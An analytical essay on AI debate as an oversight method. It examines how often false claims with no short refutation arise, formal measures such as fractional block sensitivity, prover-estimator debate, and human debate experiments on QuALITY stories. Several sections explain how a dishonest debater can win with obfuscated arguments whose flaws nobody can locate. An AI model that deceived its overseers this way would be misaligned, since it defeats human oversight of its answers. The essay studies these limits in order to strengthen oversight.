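# How often unrefutable claims arise in realistic AI oversight questions

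## What an unrefutable claim is and what its frequency would measure

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them, usually a person, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the procedure. Each system states its answer, then the two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

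Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objections until it reaches a statement the judge can assess, so the judge never sees a full comparison of the two places. This favours the truth only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Researchers are still testing how well judges do, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

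*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that in the original debate scheme, the judge could treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other side's position. The judge would then wrongly credit a false claim that nobody can refute in the space available. The more often such claims come up in real work, such as code review, scientific advice, policy analysis or AI safety research, the less anyone should trust the method.

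### What counts as a short refutation

A short refutation is evidence or reasoning that shows a claim is false and is short enough for the judge to read and check. An unrefutable claim is a false claim that has no short refutation. Applying either definition requires specifying the judge and how much the judge can read and check.

If a programmer claims that a function sorts any list of numbers correctly, one counterexample can refute the claim. For example, if the function returns 1, 3 when given the list 3, 3, 1, it has dropped a number, so the claim is false. This refutation fits on one line, and the judge can accept it without assessing the rest of the code.

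Now take the claim that a 400-page novel is cheerful on the whole, when in fact gloom slightly outweighs cheer. The honest debater, meaning the one who defends the correct answer, quotes a funeral. The liar quotes a wedding. Cheerful novels contain funerals and gloomy ones contain weddings, so neither passage settles anything, and a judge with time for ten pages is left guessing. A judge with a free weekend could read the book and see that the claim is false. (Theorists study this difference through certificate size, the smallest number of facts that someone must reveal to settle whether a claim is true or false.)

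Debaters can do more than quote, though. Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate an average over a large data set. Suppose each sentence of the novel had a score for cheerfulness and the tone of the book were the average score. The liar states the average for the whole book and for each half. If the overall average is wrong, the average for at least one half is wrong too, and the honest debater picks that half and asks for the averages of its two halves. Thirteen rounds narrow a book of 8,000 sentences to one sentence, and the judge reads only that one.

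This works against a gross lie but much less well against a slight one. If the liar overstates the average by a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale and spreads the excess evenly, the last sentence is also off by a tenth of a point, and no reader can score a sentence that finely. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) worry about a similar fragility in arguments where, say, 50 of 99 papers supposedly favour a conclusion and one misjudged paper would reverse it. It is also doubtful that tone is an average at all, since a bleak last chapter can change how everything before it reads. Irving and colleagues say their approach handles lines of evidence that combine in a way as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right result in general.

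The judge's knowledge matters as much as the judge's time. Irving and colleagues (2018) imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. A specialist might see the error at once, but a layperson can follow only if the debaters narrow the dispute to an inference so simple that its logic is clear to someone who doesn't understand its terms. Irving and colleagues leave open whether real people can judge such exchanges reliably.

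The rules of a debate can also prevent a debater from giving a refutation. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a judge, an image classifier. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one chosen in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the classifier named the digit correctly only 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. The lies that succeeded were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest program couldn't use the obvious refutation, which was to reveal a single blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

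### Three situations that look the same to the judge

An honest debater who says a claim is false may be unable to support that objection for any of three different reasons, which discussions of debate often conflate.

**No short refutation exists.** The novel with slightly more gloom than cheer is an example. Both debaters have access to every fact about the book, but no single passage rules out the false claim. Only these cases are unrefutable in the strict sense.

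**A short refutation exists but nobody can find it.** *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives the standard example. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that a security company published as a challenge to mathematicians. The honest debater says that the number is composite, runs a test that shows this, and proves that the test is sound. The liar says that the number has no smaller prime factors, and argues first that there are none below some number X, then that there are none above X. At least one of these steps must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one to attack could factor RSA-2048.

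Suppose the false step is that no prime factor lies below X. The smaller factor, a number of at most 309 digits, would refute it, and the judge could check that factor with only a computer that can divide. So the step has a short refutation, but nobody can produce it. The honest debater's test does, however, refute the liar's conclusion. A false conclusion may be easy to refute even when a false step offered in its support is not, so the two should be considered separately.

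Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would trouble a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of the test, if there were one, is much easier than factoring the number. The liar's failure to point to a mistake would then be evidence that the proof has none, whereas the honest debater's failure to say which of the liar's two steps is false would not show that both are true. They offer the example as a simplified picture of an obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. They found less artificial examples in their 2020 physics debates.

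The judge's reading time is not the bottleneck in such cases. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's effort as the number of bits the judge has to inspect. In one of their protocols, a debater writes out every elementary step of a computation, the opponent points to a step that doesn't follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always knows where to point. A real debater may be sure there is a mistake without knowing where it is.

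A claim that nobody can refute now may also become refutable later. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the two 135-digit factors of a smaller number from the same challenge, which Weis had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. Anyone can now refute a false claim about those factors by copying out a number. RSA-2048 still looks safe. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure. A month later, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms in current use, which British officials declined to identify.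 It is therefore more careful to say only that nobody has published a factor of RSA-2048.

**Some refutations are short but take a lot of work to obtain.** Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Many practical claims are like this. Suppose an AI adviser says that a new additive doubles the life of a battery. If that is false, a small table of test results would show it, but somebody has to build the cells and then charge and discharge them for months. Until then, neither debater has the table, however capable they both are. A costly refutation is one that is short once obtained but requires a new experiment, a new measurement or a long computation. The factors of RSA-896 were also a costly refutation, because finding them took 30 GPU-years. When the refutation requires computation, whether it is costly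 or impossible to find therefore depends on how much computing power people have.

The three are counted separately because they call for different remedies, and a developer who knew only the combined total wouldn't know which to fund. A judge who reads more of the novel will eventually see that the claim about its tone is false. More reading won't help with RSA-2048, which calls for a better factoring method or different debate rules, or with the battery claim, which needs a laboratory.

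### Frequency as a share of what

Suppose a company puts 100 questions to debate. (All the numbers here are invented.) The two systems make ten claims per question between them, or 1,000 in all, of which 200 are false. Of the false claims, 160 have a short refutation and 40 don't. Most of those 40 concern side issues, but on 12 questions the judge can't reach the right answer by argument without seeing that one of these claims is false. Easy checks, such as running the existing tests or looking up a figure, would have settled 70 of the 100 questions before any debate began.

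| What the count is a share of | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All claims made | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| False claims only | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| All questions, counting those whose answer turns on an unrefutable claim | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Questions that remain after easy checks, counted the same way | 12 of 30 | 40% |

All four figures describe the same debates. An optimist could quote 4% and a pessimist 40%, and both would be right.

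The share of all claims that are unrefutable is the least informative measure, because it depends on how many claims the debaters make. Another thousand true but irrelevant claims would halve it to 2% without helping the judge.

A researcher can estimate from a collection of known errors what share of false claims are unrefutable, but that share depends on who made the errors. People don't choose their honest mistakes for being hard to refute, whereas an AI system that has learned to win debates might well choose false claims for that reason. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. If trained systems learn to do the same, an estimate based on ordinary human errors will be too low.

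The share of questions is the most useful measure for someone deciding whether to rely on debate. It isn't an error rate, because the judge may guess correctly, or a debater may admit that a question is too hard to settle. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward that admission if the debater can defend it. They consider honest ignorance acceptable and worry about lies that succeed. So the 12 questions in the example are the ones where debate might fail, and how many actually go wrong depends on the judge and on whether the debaters admit when they can't settle a question.

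The last share, among questions that remain after easy checks, is always at least as large as the one before it. If an easy check fits the judge's budget and settles a question, it also shows that any false claim the answer depends on is false, so the check is itself a short refutation. Easy checks can therefore never remove any of the 12 questions. If better tests had settled 85 questions instead of 70, the share would have risen from 40% to 80% (12 of 15) with no new unrefutable claims. This share matters to someone who plans to save debate for the hard cases, but it depends as much on the quality of the easy checks as on the questions.

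The designers of an experiment also decide how much lying there will be. In the 2018 proposal, both systems may give the same answer, and neither has to lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* assigned the debaters opposing statements and forbade them to concede, so one of them had to keep defending the weaker statement. That is a sensible way to test judges, but the number of false claims in such an experiment doesn't measure how many an AI system would make if it could choose its own answer.

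No published study appears to have measured any of these four shares directly for realistic oversight questions. Barnes and Christiano give no rate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* leaves the question of whether obfuscated arguments become an obstacle in practice to future work on harder questions. An earlier theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), noted that a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer and asked under what circumstances debate tracks the truth, but left open how often those circumstances occur.

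The existing evidence is indirect. Theorists have worked out which kinds of claim lack a short refutation, but not how often people ask questions that depend on them. Other researchers have run debates in which the debaters can read a source text but the judge sees only quotations from it. These experiments start from a fixed list of questions, so they offer evidence about the share of questions that depend on unrefutable claims. Annotated collections of false claims about books, science and public policy offer evidence about the share of false claims that are unrefutable. Field records, such as those of code review, consist largely of mistakes that somebody managed to point out, so a false claim that nobody could refute is likely to be recorded as true or left out.

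## Which kinds of claim lack a short refutation in theory

Whether a false claim has a short refutation depends largely on its logical form. "Every paper in this folder supports the theory" is false if even one paper doesn't, and anyone who has found such a paper can refute the claim by showing it to the judge. "Some paper in this folder supports the theory" is a much weaker claim, but if it is false, the only way to show this from the papers is to go through all of them.

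### Certificate size, form by form

Certificate size measures this difference. Suppose a claim depends on *n* yes-or-no facts, and a fixed rule turns them into a verdict. The certificate size is the number of facts in the smallest set that settles the verdict whatever the remaining facts are. The measure comes from the study of how much of its input a program has to read. Buhrman and de Wolf survey it and several related measures in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*.

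Take a folder of 99 papers, each of which either supports a theory or doesn't.

| Claim | Papers needed to refute it, if false | Papers needed to prove it, if true |
|---|---|---|
| All of the papers support the theory | 1 | 99 |
| At least one paper supports it | 99 | 1 |
| Most of the papers (50 or more) support it | 50 | 50 |
| Exactly 50 papers support it | 50 or 51 | 99 |
| An even number of papers support it | 99 | 99 |

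In general, refuting "at least *k* of *n*" takes *n* − *k* + 1 contrary cases, because too few cases then remain to reach *k*. More cautious claims therefore take more cases to refute. Refuting the claim that at least 95 of the 99 papers support the theory takes five contrary papers, while refuting the claim that at least five do takes 95. The last row of the table is an extreme case, since any unread paper could change the answer.

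When a claim rests on many considerations, the length of its shortest refutation depends on how they are weighed. Suppose an adviser weighs twelve considerations and says a company should move to a new building. If the building has no fire exit, and that outweighs everything else, that one fact refutes the claim. If the twelve count equally and the adviser needs seven in favour, a refutation takes six against. If the importance of each consideration depends on the others (a long commute matters less if staff can work from home), the judge may need all twelve, as in the example of the even number of papers. The adviser can also dispute the weights, which aren't facts in the folder.

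A claim can also combine forms. One function that no test covers would refute "Every function in this program has a test that covers it", but the judge would have to look through all the tests to confirm that none covers that function.

### What changes when a debater has to commit

These sizes assume that a debater who makes a false claim gives no further details, but in a debate the opponent can ask for them. If a liar says that some paper supports the theory, the honest debater asks which one, the liar names a paper, and the judge reads only that paper, so the refutation shrinks from 99 papers to one. Asking for details also works for the program. The honest debater names a function, the liar has to name the test that covers it, and the judge looks at one function and one test.

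Asking a debater for an instance isn't always fair, though. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater knows that the number has a factor but can't name one, so a judge who treated every failure to give an instance as a concession would sometimes rule against an honest debater.

Li and colleagues give an example of a claim about a majority. An AI agent has carried out a project in quantitative social science and says that one of its modelling assumptions is justified. The judge would accept this if most of 99 published papers were correct and supported the assumption. If at most 49 meet both conditions, an opponent who starts from scratch has to show the judge 50 that don't. At an hour per paper, the judge would need more than a working week to check them.

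Suppose the agent must also label every paper as supporting or not. If it labels 66 as supporting when at most 49 do, at least 17 of those labels are false. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false label. Ten different papers picked this way will include a false label about 96% of the time. The judge then reads ten papers instead of 50, and nobody needs to know in advance which labels are false.

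If the agent labels only 50 papers as supporting, there may be only one false label. One random check then has a 1/50 chance of finding it, ten checks have a 20% chance, and only checking all 50 is certain to find it. An opponent who knows which label is false can still refute the agent with one paper. Committing the agent to labels therefore guarantees a short refutation for a claim that previously had none, whatever the margin, but a narrow margin can make that refutation very hard to find.

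Li and colleagues deal with narrow margins by changing the rule for who wins. In their protocol, the first debater, Alice, breaks a claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. If the second debater, Bob, shows that Alice's conclusion depends too delicately on her answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities set by the protocol, and the debate moves on to it.

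However, some true claims also lose under this test. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice labels 50 and Bob objects. She could pass the test by falsely labelling another 16, but a random check would then expose her about a quarter of the time, even though her conclusion is right.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues define "too delicately" using a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which depends on Alice's labels and on the rule that turns them into a conclusion. A sensitive block is a set of labels such that reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. If Alice labels 66 papers as supporting, any 17 of those labels form a sensitive block.

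Suppose a liar wants the conclusion to be wrong every time but each individual label to be wrong as rarely as possible. With 66 supporting labels, the liar's best plan is to make 17 of them false, chosen at random, so each is false with probability 17/66. The sensitivity ρ is one divided by that probability, here 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give a rounded value of 4 for a two-thirds majority. With 50 supporting labels, one false label is enough, so each is false with probability 1/50 and ρ is 50.

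Formally, ρ is the solution of a linear program, which is a problem of maximising a sum under constraints that are also sums:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,
subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every block, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain label *i*, for every *i*.

Each sensitive block gets a weight w_B, and the weights of the blocks containing any one label may add up to at most 1. For the 66 papers, the solution gives every set of 17 the same weight, for a total of 66/17.

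Every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual tells Bob what to check:

minimise Σ t_i over all labels *i*,
subject to t_i ≥ 0 for every label, and Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the labels in B, for every sensitive block B.

Bob checks label *i* with probability t_i/ρ. Correcting all of Alice's false labels would produce the true conclusion, which is the opposite of hers, so those labels form a sensitive block and their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore checks a false label with probability at least 1/ρ. For the 66 papers, every t_i is 1/17, so Bob picks one of the 66 with equal probability.

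If each t_i had to be either 0 or 1, the dual would give the certificate size instead. For the 66 papers, that size is 50, the number of labels Bob would have to confirm to be certain of a majority. With fractional weights, he can settle for a decent chance of catching a lie.

Certificate size and ρ rank the forms of claim quite differently. "All 99 papers support the theory" has the shortest possible refutation, a single paper that doesn't support it. But if Alice makes this claim, one false label is enough to make her wrong, so ρ is 99, the highest possible value for 99 papers. Long mathematical proofs are similar because every step has to be valid, and a bad step is slow to find even though it is quick to show once found.

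This problem is worse when the checker is human. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, discuss an organiser who checks an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its *J* requirements, checking a requirement at random exposes the conflict with probability 1/*J*. More checks would help, but each one is another chance for the organiser to reject a correct schedule by mistake. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks. If a single failed check means rejection, an organiser who checks all 200 will accept a correct schedule only about 13% of the time.

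### The cost of longer arguments

Real arguments have several layers. A paper's correctness may depend on 99 sub-claims, and each of those on 99 more. With three layers, there are 970,299 statements at the bottom, far too many to check. Li and colleagues prove that if ρ is within the limit at every layer, a false claim loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where *d* is the number of layers. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this minimum probability is one in 64, so about 190 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. With ρ = 50, it drops to one in 125,000.

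They also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask how a person would judge a particular question but can't use how people reach their judgments. For any checker that asks *m* questions, they construct a second set of human judgments that reverses the final answer. The checker can tell this set from the original with an advantage of at most *m*/ρ^d. A checker who wants to be right 95% of the time in both cases must therefore ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, or 58 in the example with ρ = 4. The bound holds even if the checker sees Alice's whole argument and has an honest Bob to help, as long as the questions at the bottom are all different.

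The count includes the questions Bob asks while searching. If Bob already knows where the flaw is, one judgment is enough. So the theorem limits how fast debaters can find refutations, but it doesn't show that long arguments lack them. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob's own ability, or some weakening of the black-box assumption, might offer a way past the limit. In other areas of theory, dropping that assumption has led to much stronger protocols, but Li and colleagues doubt that those methods would work here, because they would require something like the source code of human judgment.

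### Prover-estimator debate

An earlier protocol takes a different approach to errors that nobody can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) revises a 2025 proposal. Alice, the prover, again breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable various combinations of answers are. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until a person judges the last sub-claim. If Alice got the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob was.

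Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob says that exactly one is false, which implies that Alice's conclusion is false, and gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. If Alice disputes his figure for one sub-claim, that sub-claim will probably be true, so his figure will be off by only ten percentage points and she will earn very little. Bob would have had to find the false sub-claim in ordinary debate, but here Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities, which she can't do either.

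Bob could abuse this by casting a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of getting the wrong answer, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, however the errors go together. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, which gives ρ = 4. That is the same figure as for a two-thirds majority of papers, and for good reason: Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated at the true answers, is at most ρ. (The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error, and all three are also authors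 of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.)

So the two protocols handle the same class of problems, but their guarantees differ. In prover-estimator debate, honesty is rewarded on average over many questions, and Bob has to adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues' protocol gives a guarantee for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob's computation in prover-estimator debate grows roughly as 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in one step, so it is manageable for three or four sub-claims but not for 99 papers.

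Under both protocols, Alice tends to lose when an argument is unstable, whether her claim is true or false, because the rules don't distinguish the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety. For a developer this is an improvement, because a true claim that loses does less harm than a false claim that wins. But hard cases remain, because the rules that stop false claims from winning when nobody can refute them also make true claims lose when nobody can defend them.

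Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument more robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an AI system submitting code could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. They also hope that problems fall into two classes. Some depend precisely on every step, as mathematical proofs do, and a computer proof checker could handle those. Others rest on a lot of noisy evidence and would suit debate. It's not obvious that practical questions divide this neatly. One wrong line can break a large program, but programs often lack a specification precise enough for a proof checker to be useful.

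### Does every bad argument have an explanation?

Everything so far assumes a fixed rule that connects a conclusion to facts a person can check. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) tries to defend debate without that assumption. (Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones.) He assumes instead that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning an explanation of why it is bad. A misleading defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too, and so on.

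The assumption extends an idea about values. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asks whether a world could be terrible by human standards in a way nobody could explain to a human. At first he thinks it must be possible, since people can take in only a finite number of descriptions and nothing ensures that every world beyond those is good. But human values come from humans. If a trustworthy AI system could not even roughly summarize which value a world violated, it would be hard to see in what sense the world violated human values at all. Demski regards this hypothesis as neither clearly true nor clearly false, and makes a parallel case for arguments by asking what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could describe.

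Even if Armstrong is right, his case doesn't easily extend to debate. A two-line summary is enough in his example because the listener already trusts the speaker. The judge in a debate doesn't know which side to trust, and a liar can also say "this would violate your values in ways I can only summarise." One commenter on Demski's post similarly objected that the judge needs both a description of the flaw and the ability to see that it fits the argument.

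Demski's assumption also puts no limit on how long a defeater can be. Another commenter imagined a ten-minute argument that takes twenty minutes to rebut, a rebuttal that takes forty minutes to answer, and so on. Six turns would last ten and a half hours. Every bad argument could therefore have a defeater, and a judge with one hour would still hear no short refutation.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different problem in the comments. Even if every bad argument has a defeater, the judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones unless at least some good arguments have none. If a clever debater can always find a convincing reply, true or false, then no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play. Demski accepted this. He cautiously guessed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, but that dishonest replies might be much harder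 to find than honest ones. This position is weaker than his original one because it depends on how hard lies are to find during training rather than on whether refutations exist.

They also discussed arguments that never end. A liar can say that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, that 2 + 3 = 6 because 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each sum would follow from the next. But if the liar has to say where the chain ends, the judge can check the last sum and see that it is false. Shah doubted that this requirement would work for every question. He thought that some questions presumably have no argument for their correct answer that a person can verify within a fixed number of steps.

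Some claims have no short refutation because the evidence no longer exists. Demski's example is what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If a debater says fish, nobody can refute it. Shah replied that an AI system should answer that nobody knows, and that this answer should win because the other debater can be challenged to do better and will fail. That seems right if the rules allow such an answer, but it doesn't help if the judge must choose between two specific answers, such as fish and lentils.

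### From forms to frequency

The theorems determine exactly which questions a given limit on ρ excludes. If a developer allows ρ up to 4, an honest debater can defend "most of the 99 papers support this" only if at least 66 do, and the opposite answer only if at most 33 do. For any true count from 34 to 65, neither side has an acceptable argument of this form. Raising the limit to 10 narrows that range to 45 to 54, but with three layers of argument, the number of debates needed rises from about 64 to about 1,000.

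We can't derive from a theorem how often real questions fall into that gap. If every count from 0 to 99 were equally likely, a limit of 4 would exclude 32% of questions and a limit of 10 would exclude 10%. But there is no reason to expect an even spread. People probably debate a question more often when the evidence on it is divided, which would raise the share. The share could also be lower, because an honest debater needs only one stable argument, and it doesn't have to rest on a count of papers. A single large, well-run trial might settle the same question. Estimating the share requires checking which arguments are available for actual questions.

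## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the source text

In some debate experiments, two debaters read a short story and argue over a question about it, while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Hiding the rest of the story simulates the gap in knowledge between an expert AI system and a supervisor who knows less.

In these experiments, both debaters can read the source text in under an hour, and it contains everything that could refute a false answer. If the honest debater still can't refute one, either the text contains no short refutation or the debater overlooked it. The experiments therefore offer evidence about claims that are unrefutable in the strict sense, but very little about claims whose refutation requires a lot of work, such as testing a battery or factoring a large number.

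### How much of a story a question needs

Most of these experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. The texts are mostly science fiction stories and average about 5,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Pang, Parrish and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers.

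Two groups of readers then tried each question. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit. About half of the questions count as hard, meaning that most of the timed readers got them wrong.

The unhurried readers also rated how much of the text someone needs to answer correctly. On hard questions, 26.1% of the ratings were for at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% on easy ones. The shares for at least a long paragraph or two were 81.3% and 73.9%, respectively.

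These ratings are only weak evidence that about a quarter of hard questions depend on claims with no short refutation, because the raters barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers to the questions themselves.

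If each rater had picked "at least a third" at random 26.1% of the time, then with three raters per question, at least one would have picked it on 60% of the hard questions, and all three on fewer than 2%. The actual ratings are a little more consistent than that, but they don't identify a particular quarter of the questions. The debates also show that the ratings measure something other than the length of a refutation.

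### Debates between people

The most informative of these experiments is in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues. Its 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023.

The debates used hard questions about science fiction stories, all of which every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might settle them. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong answer that readers most often called the best distractor.

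The judge first gave each answer a probability, which was nearly always close to 50%. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software confirmed were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided after each round whether to continue.

To discourage judges from dragging the whole story out of the debaters, the scoring rule charged for extra rounds. A judge who continued the debate *t* times and ended with probability *p* on the correct answer scored

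log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer scored −1, while a judge who was certain of the right answer scored 0 minus a penalty for the rounds used.

For comparison, people from the same group of 19 also judged consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The expert could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge had access to the same amount of material as in a debate.

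Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.04). Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong. Judges who saw a thirtieth of a story came within about nine percentage points of that maximum.

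The same experiment with GPT-4 as the debater is now mainly of historical interest. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. The model often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate.

### Why a refutation can be shorter than the context

The average story had 27,700 characters. Showing the judge a third of it, about 9,200 characters, would take 19 rounds if both debaters used their full allowance of quotations, or 37 turns if the honest debater quoted alone. Each extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05 points, so 18 extra rounds would lower it by 0.9, almost as much as the judge could gain by moving from 50% confidence to certainty. In practice, the judges saw about 970 characters.

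They could do so well with so little of the text because a debater has already found the relevant passages and only has to show them, while a reader who doesn't know the answer has to search for them among irrelevant ones.

One of the published debates is about a spy story called *The Cool War*. Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

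The dishonest debater had an excellent quotation from Pashkov, who says during the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." But the honest debater found that Pashkov later plants an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and that the arrested Cubans say a fat little Russian framed them. The judge's probability for the correct answer started at 50%, fell to 30%, rose to 60% and finished at 99%.

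The honest debater quoted fewer than 130 words in total. A rater could still reasonably say that this question needs most of the text, because the sale comes in the first third of the story and the arrests in the last quarter. The quoted passages don't strictly prove the other answer false, since Pashkov could have had both motives. They convinced the judge partly because the opponent never disputed them.

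In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer. When the judge asked what evidence an opponent would use, the consultant mentioned the arrests but called them a tough sell. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. The refutation was in the story both times, but only the debate included someone with a reason to present it.

Debaters can also convey context without quoting the text. If one summarises the plot and the other doesn't object, the judge has some reason to believe the summary. Michael and colleagues suspect this is why debaters quoted less per round than consultants did, even though the debaters were more useful to the judge.

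The accuracy figure alone doesn't rule out a large share of unrefutable claims. If we exclude the ratings for only a sentence or two, about 32% of the remaining ratings on hard questions (26.1 out of 81.3) are for at least a third of the text. If judges had guessed on 32% of the questions and answered the rest correctly, they would have scored 84%, which is what they did score.

This looks like a coincidence, though. The two best judges together judged 36 debates and were right in all of them. If 12 of those had been coin tosses, the chance of getting all 12 right would have been about one in 4,000. They were the best two of as many as 19 judges, so we should expect some luck, but this would be a lot. Most of the other judges' mistakes also had ordinary causes.

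### A rough count from the misjudged debates

Michael and colleagues tagged every debate that a judge got wrong with the likely reasons, sometimes several for one debate. Judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates, which means 24 or 25 wrong verdicts, and the reported tag percentages are consistent with 24.

Two of the tags describe problems that resemble an unrefutable claim. "Correct answer is implicit" means the question requires large inferences or guesses beyond the text, and it applied to 4% of the misjudged debates, or one debate. "Focuses on semantics" means the question hinges on slight differences in meaning, and it applied to 8%, or two debates. Counting only the first tag gives 1 debate in 154, or 0.6%. Counting both, and assuming they never applied to the same debate, gives 3 in 154, or 1.9%.

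Far more often, a refutation or a better argument was available but did not change the judge's decision. In 11 of the misjudged debates (46%), the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. A more skilled debater or a more patient judge might have corrected these mistakes.

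The estimate of 1 to 3 in 154 is crude, and most of the corrections that it needs would raise it.

The tags cover only wrong verdicts. A judge who can't tell which answer is right will still guess correctly about half the time, and nobody tagged those debates. If judges guessed on every question of this kind, the true count would be about twice as high, or 2 to 6 debates (1.3% to 3.9%). On the other hand, a debate with one of these two tags may also have had an inattentive judge or a careless debater, and the verdict might have been right if that person had done better.

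The sample is also small. If the correct count for the 154 debates were 3, sampling error would still allow a rate of up to about 5.6%. Some debates shared a question, so the 154 covered only a little over 100 different questions.

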